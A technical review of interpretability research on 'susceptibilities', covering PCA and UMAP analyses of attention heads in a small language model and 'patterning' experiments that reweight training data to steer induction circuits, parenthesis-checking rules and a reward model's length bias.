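| PC1 | 85.78% | All heads, with the same sign |
| PC2 | 10.76% | Positive: 0:1. Negative: 1:0 to 1:5 |
| PC3 | 1.63% | Positive: 0:0, 0:5. Negative: 0:2, 0:7, 1:6, 1:7 |

The result for the second layer matches the per-token PCA. PC2 loads strongly on all six multigram heads (counting the bracket-matching heads 1:3 and 1:5) but not on the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7. If the two exceptions were chosen at random from the layer's eight heads, they would be the induction heads one time in 28.

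It provides less support for an induction circuit spanning both layers. In the per-token PCA, the first-layer previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and current-token head 0:5 had the same sign. Here only 0:1 stands out on PC2, and 0:5 has the opposite sign from the induction heads on PC3.

Baker and colleagues call this an independent check, but they also say the agreement is unsurprising, because the response to a dataset is the average of the responses to its tokens. The analysis mainly adds the earlier checkpoints, which make the components harder to interpret. The table mixes differences between datasets with changes over time, so two heads that respond to different kinds of text can still have similar loadings because their responses grew during the same period. Subtracting the average over datasets at each checkpoint before running PCA would remove much of this effect.

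### Which findings depend on UMAP

The trajectory analysis cannot confirm the fin, because averages over whole datasets do not show which tokens lie together. The evidence for each feature of the pictures comes from the per-token tables and from the other three training runs:

| Feature | Evidence without UMAP | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long main axis | PC1 | All four |
| Induction patterns opposite word ends | PC2 | All four |
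| Fin of tokens after runs of spaces | Averages by run length, but not the first three components | All four |
| Separate spacing group at step 9,000 | None reported | Two of four |

To guard against false patterns, Wang and colleagues redrew the pictures with the number of neighbours ranging from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed anything that did not appear in every version. The spacing group at step 9,000 also stayed separate when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125. These checks make it unlikely that the features result from one choice of setting, but they can't rule out distortions that UMAP produces at every setting.

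The size of the fin could be such a distortion. In a plot of the first three principal components, the fin disappears and its tokens form the densest visible cluster of spacing tokens, as would be expected if UMAP had spread a compact group over a large area. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the fin depends on PC4 and later components, which UMAP preserves and the plot leaves out. Those components explain only 1.61 per cent of the variance, so tokens differ little in these directions on average, but the differences could still be large for the tokens in the fin. Similarly, numbers form a streak in the UMAP picture and stand out only on PC5.

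Researchers could test whether the differences are large enough to matter by fitting a linear model that predicts the length of a run of spaces from the sixteen susceptibilities, then checking its predictions on texts not used to fit it. Separate texts are important because two spaces in the same run have nearly identical contexts and may be neighbours for that reason alone.

The fin itself is unlikely to be a result of sampling noise, because it appeared in all four training runs, with the colours in roughly the same places even though different heads had taken on the induction role. How it formed is much less certain. A separate group of spacing tokens appeared in the first two runs but not in the other two, and Wang and colleagues studied the first run more closely than the other three. They also used the same four checkpoints for every run, so their pictures would not show a group that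 separated and rejoined between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

Even in the first run, the apparent separation and rejoining could depend on a few tokens that link the group to the body. Gordon and colleagues, who also used UMAP with 45 neighbours, warn that too few neighbours can produce misleading clusters. To judge their own clusters of related tokens, they used conductance, which measures how strongly a group is connected to the points outside it. They calculated it from distances between the susceptibilities themselves. Calculating conductance this way for the spacing tokens at each checkpoint would show whether the group really separated and rejoined.

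## Interventions: changing training data to change the network

Watching a network train shows which changes happen together, but not which ones cause the others. In the response matrix, repeated phrases separated from other tokens at about the time the induction circuit formed. A third change, such as the model's growing use of context, could have caused both. Changing the training data is a stronger test. If the matrix correctly links a pattern in the data to a structure in the network, then training on more or less of that pattern should strengthen or weaken the structure, and researchers can check this with measurements that don't involve susceptibilities.

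Even a correct prediction isn't conclusive if a much simpler rule would have picked the same data. The most informative comparison is therefore with data chosen without susceptibilities, but few experiments so far include this comparison.

### From a wanted change to a change of data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet work backwards from a wanted change in a network to a change in its training data. Let $\mu$ be the list of posterior averages of several observables, such as the component losses of sixteen heads. Let $dq_k$ be a small change in the share of the data that goes to token $k$, with all the changes adding up to zero. To first order, the effects of different tokens simply add, so the definition of a susceptibility gives

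$$d\mu = n\beta\,X\,dq.$$

Here the response matrix $X$ has one row per observable and one column per token. To interpret a network, researchers ask which $d\mu$ follows from a given $dq$. Patterning fixes a target $d\mu^*$ and solves for $dq$. With sixteen rows and many thousands of columns, a great many changes of data reach the same target. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $X^\dagger$ picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

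$$dq = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,X^\dagger d\mu^*.$$

If no change of data reaches the target, this formula comes as close to it as possible.

For example, suppose that $n\beta=1$ and that three tokens have susceptibilities of $-2$, $1$ and $1$ for one head and $0$, $1$ and $-1$ for another. To lower the first head's average by 0.06 without affecting the second, the formula raises the first token's share by 0.02 and lowers the other two by 0.01 each.

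The singular value decomposition of $X$ is a sum of terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, each linking a pattern $v_k$ in the data to a group of observables $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. The pseudo-inverse splits the target into the directions $u_k$ and multiplies each part by $1/\sigma_k$. This can go wrong when a link is weak, because a small $\sigma_k$ requires a large change to the data.

Weak links are also the hardest to measure. If sampling error shifts every singular value by up to 0.02, a true value of 1 gives a multiplier between 0.98 and 1.02, while a true value of 0.1 gives one between 8.3 and 12.5. A true value of 0.02 could be measured as zero, in which case the pseudo-inverse drops the term, or as a tiny number, which gives an enormous multiplier. That multiplier could lead to a drastic change in the data based mostly on noise.

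Elliott and Murfet recommend a ridge-regularised inverse, which replaces $1/\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ for some chosen $\lambda>0$. With $\lambda=0.01$:

| Singular value | Pseudo-inverse multiplier | Ridge multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

No multiplier can exceed 5 at this setting, but the ridge version undershoots. At a singular value of 0.1, it produces only half of the wanted change. For any fixed $\lambda$, the ridge inverse of an estimated matrix converges to the ridge inverse of the true one under the same conditions that make the estimates themselves converge, which is not guaranteed for the plain pseudo-inverse. Neither of the two experimental papers on patterning used the ridge version.

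In practice, researchers change the data by giving each example a weight $\rho_i = 1+\varepsilon s_i$ in the training loss. The formula gives the direction $s$. It holds only for small $\varepsilon$, but in the experiments researchers use large values, which they choose by trial.

### Speeding up or blocking the induction circuit

The simplest target is a single term of the decomposition. Wang and Murfet chose $u_2$ because the second principal component (PC2) of the small language model's response matrix seemed to reflect the induction circuit. For this target, the formula gives a change of data along $v_2$. They measured susceptibilities for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps and gave every token a PC2 score. Repeated phrases tend to have strongly negative scores. In one biology abstract, rare technical terms had such scores only from their second appearance onward.

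They then trained four new networks for each setting on this text, for up to about 20,000 steps, going through it several times. Tokens with scores above 0 had a weight of 1, and tokens with scores below $-2$ had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Between those scores, the weight changed linearly. Wang and Murfet checked whether the circuit had formed by measuring the attention patterns typical of induction heads and previous-token heads, which doesn't require susceptibilities.

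| Weight on tokens below $-2$ | Induction heads | PC2's share of variance (one network each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

This is good evidence that PC2 picks out data on which the circuit depends, but weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find such data. When the tokens have a weight of 0, training hardly rewards predicting repetitions, so one would expect few induction heads however the researchers had found the tokens. The only control was unweighted training. It would have been useful to compare the results with reweighting by the plain definition of an induction pattern in *Structural Inference*, and with removing the same number of tokens at random.

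The weights also follow the formula only loosely. The pattern $v_2$ contrasts repetitions with word ends, so promoting the circuit should also reduce the weight on word ends, but that weight stayed at 1. Changing a weight from 1 to 0 or 4 is also larger than the small changes the formula assumes. The experiment therefore tests roughly which data matter, but not how large the response should be.

PC2's share of the variance isn't a reliable measure of the circuit's strength either. It dropped when the circuit was missing, but didn't rise when the circuit was stronger. The original network's share was 2.24 per cent, so the difference between its share and the new unweighted network's is almost as large as the difference between the shares at weights of 1 and 4.

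The interventions also had drawbacks. On the original data, the unweighted network had the lowest loss and the network with a weight of 0 had the highest, so forming the circuit sooner didn't make the model better overall. Blocking the circuit also changed the susceptibilities for word parts, word ends, numbers and left delimiters. Collecting the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, which would take less computation.

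### Choosing between two algorithms

A second experiment used networks that decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is badly nested, such as "())(". A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the counts. The excluded strings show which rule a network has learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that only compares counts accepts them.

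The response matrix had two rows, one for each observable. The observables were the excess loss of the whole network near a nesting solution and near a counting solution. Since the posterior favours the solution with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) when losses are equal, Wang and Murfet set a target that lowers the LLC of the solution they want and raises that of the other. If the two rows have the same length, the pseudo-inverse gives each example a weight proportional to its susceptibility at the unwanted solution minus its susceptibility at the wanted one. *Patterning* also assumes that the rows are at right angles, but this assumption affects only the overall size of the weights.

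Wang and Murfet did not use these weights directly. They measured 1,024 training strings on 30 networks from an earlier study by other researchers, compared the three best nesting networks with the three clearest counting networks, and looked at the strings with the largest differences. One kind, which they called "almost nested", would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. These strings had high susceptibility for nesting networks. The other kind, "almost equal", had high susceptibility for counting networks. In these strings the counts differ by two, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones for much of the string. (Some correctly nested strings had equally extreme values, but Wang and Murfet set them aside because they were harder to describe.)

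They then wrote programs to generate more strings of each kind. The first new dataset replaced over a third of the incorrect strings with almost nested ones, and the second replaced about two-thirds with almost equal ones. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the data:

| Training data | Predicted shift | LLCs on the new data | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
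|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| Extra almost nested | Towards counting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra almost equal | Towards nesting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went the way Wang and Murfet predicted. In the first, all 100 networks learned to count. The two datasets also serve as controls for each other. Both replaced a large part of the incorrect strings, so disturbing the data can't by itself explain the opposite results.

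The second dataset worked, but not in the way Wang and Murfet intended. They had designed it to raise the LLC of counting solutions, but it lowered every LLC, and lowered those of nesting solutions the most. They suggest that the change was too large for a linear approximation. The discrepancy may also have arisen because they selected strings using a verbal description of some extreme examples instead of the formula's weights.

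Someone who understood both rules might have chosen similar strings without any sampling. In both almost nested and almost equal strings, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two. In an almost nested string, closing parentheses outnumber opening ones only at the last two positions, so a network that checks for such an excess has little to detect. In an almost equal string, the excess often lasts much longer. But the susceptibilities pointed to this difference in a random sample of strings, which is useful when nobody knows the rules in advance.

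### Removing one fin and growing another

The appendix to *Patterning* describes two simpler experiments with the small language model, in which the researchers designed the data by hand. To remove the spacing fin, they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, or with a single new line if the run ended in new lines. The tokens that had formed the fin spread out along the body instead. To grow a similar fin for delimiters, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets, chosen at random, with runs of 1 to 50 of the same bracket. A new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters.

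These experiments test whether the response matrix changes when the data change. They don't test the pseudo-inverse, because susceptibilities played no part in choosing the data. The spacing result is more convincing because Wang and Murfet measured both networks on the original text, so the difference must come from training. They measured the delimiter fin on the modified text, which has long runs of brackets that the original text lacks. Measuring the original network on that text would show whether the fin depends on what the new network learned.

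Loss barely changed in the delimiter experiment. The network trained without spacing runs did slightly worse on the original data and about equally well on the modified data, which suggests that the damage was mostly limited to runs of spaces. But the susceptibilities for numbers also changed in both experiments, so neither intervention was perfectly targeted.

### Debiasing a reward model

These networks are all tiny, but *Patterning in Practice* applies the method to a reward model with nine billion weights. Wang and colleagues work at an organisation called Resolution rather than Timaeus, but Wang and Murfet co-wrote both patterning papers, so this is not an outside replication.

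Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that are longer or have more lists and headings. In public preference datasets, people chose the longer of two answers 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and reward models amplify this mild tendency. Wang and colleagues trained the language model Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of answers from the public Skywork collection. If the model gives the chosen answer a score of $r^+$ and the rejected one $r^-$, the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function.

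They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the Easy split the correct answer has the richer style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the incorrect answer has the richer style. A biased model therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

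The observables were the average losses on these splits, with all the weights free to vary, rather than component losses. The study therefore provides no evidence about the roles of individual heads, but it also avoids the two-chain estimate and the missing ratio $Z_C/Z$. Wang and colleagues describe the method as close to selecting data with influence functions. They used RMSProp-SGLD and took 30 steps between draws, which should give better samples than the settings in *Structural Inference*.

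Their main target was $(2,-1,-2)$, meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. A finer target treated five subject areas separately, giving fifteen observables. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs, with a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, in the last column:

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
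| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the first target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. This greatly reduced the model's bias but did not improve its overall judgement, because it lost as much accuracy on Easy as it gained on Hard. In open-ended chat, final accuracy was almost equal on Easy (65.5 per cent) and Hard (65.9 per cent), but was 74.3 per cent on Normal. Differences in style therefore still seem to disturb the model's choices, though no longer mainly in one direction.

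Wang and colleagues also tried weights based only on length. These overcorrected, so that Hard accuracy ended up above Easy accuracy, and they reduced performance on RewardBench 2 much more than the susceptibility-based weights did. The earlier experiments lacked a simple comparison like this one, which shows that the susceptibilities did more than penalise long answers. The difference in word count between the two answers explains only about 5 per cent of the variance in the three-observable weights. Once the lengths matched, formatting had almost no separate effect on those weights.

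The researchers compare their Hard gain of 14.2 points with that of SteerRM, another group's method that suppresses formatting features inside an already trained reward model. SteerRM's best gain was 13.2 points when it used examples from RM-Bench and 10.3 otherwise. The comparison is rough because SteerRM was tested on other reward models. SteerRM also needs no retraining, while computing the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. Running the same pseudo-inverse with ordinary influence functions would be more informative, because it would show whether sampling from a posterior is worth the computation.

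The evaluation also somewhat favours the method. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench for both the observables and the main scores, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength of the reweighting. A benchmark not used in these choices would be a better test.

The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good model should prefer a real answer to a refusal here, but with the three-observable target, Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training weights. The 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs.

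When those weights were reset to 1 and the model was retrained, the fall was 13.3 points instead of 44.1, with no loss of the Hard gain. This is one of the best-controlled results in the work on patterning because it tests a specific explanation with a second intervention. The fifteen-observable target also avoided most of the damage, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

The weights partly carried over to other models. With no new susceptibilities measured, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a Gemma model with two billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Transfer within a family reduces the computation the method needs. It also suggests that the weights depend on features these models share rather than on details of the one network that Wang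 and colleagues measured.

The changes in this study were well outside the range where the linear formula is reliable. Under the formula, the three-observable weights would lower the Hard loss by about 2. A model that always gives even odds has a loss of 0.69, so such a drop would probably take the loss below zero, which is impossible. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, rising to 18 per cent with the fifteen-observable target. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used a positive weight. If the model scores the originally chosen answer 2 points higher, the swapped pair pushes against that preference about 7.4 times as hard as the negative weight would. They conclude that the theory supplies a useful direction and that its success with changes this large is an empirical finding.

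### The posterior and the optimiser

Even for small changes, the equation for $d\mu$ predicts the result of retraining only if the posterior reflects what training does. *Patterning* describes this link between the posterior and training as a hypothesis with some support, and presents its own results as further evidence.

The two can differ even in a model with one weight. In the earlier example with $L=w^2$, the tokens whose loss is $1.5w^2$ have a negative susceptibility. But giving these tokens more weight in training leaves the minimum at $w=0$, so retraining with gradient descent produces the same network.

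This problem particularly affects component losses because their slope is zero at a minimum. Benchmark losses usually have a nonzero slope there, so the reward-model study has the better theoretical basis in this respect, even though its changes were too large for the linear formula.

The posterior also has no training steps, so the formula can't predict that a circuit will form sooner. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in a network that already had an induction circuit. The local posterior covers small changes to that network, and probably few of the sampled networks lack the circuit. A simpler explanation for the faster formation is that a token with four times the weight contributes four times the gradient. The faster formation makes patterning more credible as a way to choose data, but it is little evidence that the posterior describes training.

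The parenthesis experiment comes closer to testing the Bayesian account, which predicts which of two solutions training will favour. For both new datasets, the LLC of one solution relative to the other changed in the direction that matched the solutions the networks learned. But there were only two new datasets, and the new data may also have changed how quickly networks learn each rule, which could produce the same result even if the posterior played no role.

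A direct test would change the weights on the training data by only a few per cent and compare the resulting change in the average component losses with $n\beta X\,dq$. Doubling the reweighting should double the change. The test would work only if the response to a small perturbation can be distinguished from the ordinary variation between training runs.

### Perturbing the optimiser

In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) measured that variation for a different kind of perturbation. Truong, who is not part of the group behind susceptibilities, used one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around after 96. For 200 steps, Truong tripled the weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and then restored it, leaving the data unchanged.

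Training resumed from each of 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs, three times with this pulse and three times without it. The two branches in each pair started from the same weights and trained on the same examples in the same order, so only the pulse differed. The response was the difference between their test losses after 500 steps, on a logarithmic scale.

Truong then compared the variance of the response between checkpoints with its variance between repeats at the same checkpoint:

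$$\rho = \frac{0.1334}{0.1334+0.0095} \approx 0.93.$$

A value of 1 would mean that every repeat gave the same response. The loss typically differed by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and about 1.25 between repeats, so the response depended mostly on the checkpoint. $\rho$ had fallen to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and to 0.53 after 2,000. Differences between checkpoints kept growing, but differences between repeats grew much faster.

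Truong also asked whether one could predict the response by inspecting the network. Fifteen measurements of the network's weights, internal activity and gradients helped predict how a checkpoint's response would differ from its run's average, beyond what could be predicted from the size of the weights and the losses. The correlation on held-out runs was 0.33 to 0.46.

The same measurements were less useful for finding a checkpoint in another run that would respond similarly. Adding them reduced the difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1 per cent. To test this gain, Truong shuffled the part of the measurements that the simpler quantities couldn't predict, and 30 of the 100 shuffled versions reduced the difference at least as much. Information that predicts a response within a run may therefore not show which checkpoints are similar across runs.

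The test behind this negative result could easily have missed a signal as weak as the one measured in the real data. Truong added an artificial signal to find out how strong a real one would have to be for the test to detect it, and the threshold was 7.7 times the strength of the measured signal. Truong concludes that lack of sensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the result, but makes no claim about signals below the threshold, which include the measured one.

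Truong's study does not test susceptibilities directly. It changed the optimiser and measured the loss of the whole network after further training, whereas a susceptibility describes how a change of data affects an average over a posterior, usually for one component of the network. The study does show that real training can respond reproducibly to a small perturbation, at least over a short period in one simple task. Any successful prediction of such responses requires this. As Truong points out, work on susceptibilities has no counterpart to this measurement of reproducibility. Repeating the sampling chains reveals the error in an estimated susceptibility, but not how much the response of actual training varies.

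The decline in $\rho$ suggests that predictions may be less reliable over longer periods. Patterning experiments run for thousands of steps, but they also keep the changed weights throughout, which may produce a larger and steadier effect than a brief pulse. Their results across several random starts, and across Gemma models of different sizes, are more direct evidence that information from one network can help steer another. But those results concern average effects, while Truong's matching test required pairing individual checkpoints, which is more demanding.

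Truong's design would also work for changes to training data. Researchers could measure susceptibilities at a checkpoint, give one pattern slightly more weight for a few hundred steps, and run a matched branch without the change. Repeating this with different batches would show how much of the response is reproducible. They could then compare the reproducible part with the predicted change for each head. The experiment wouldn't require retraining the network from the start.
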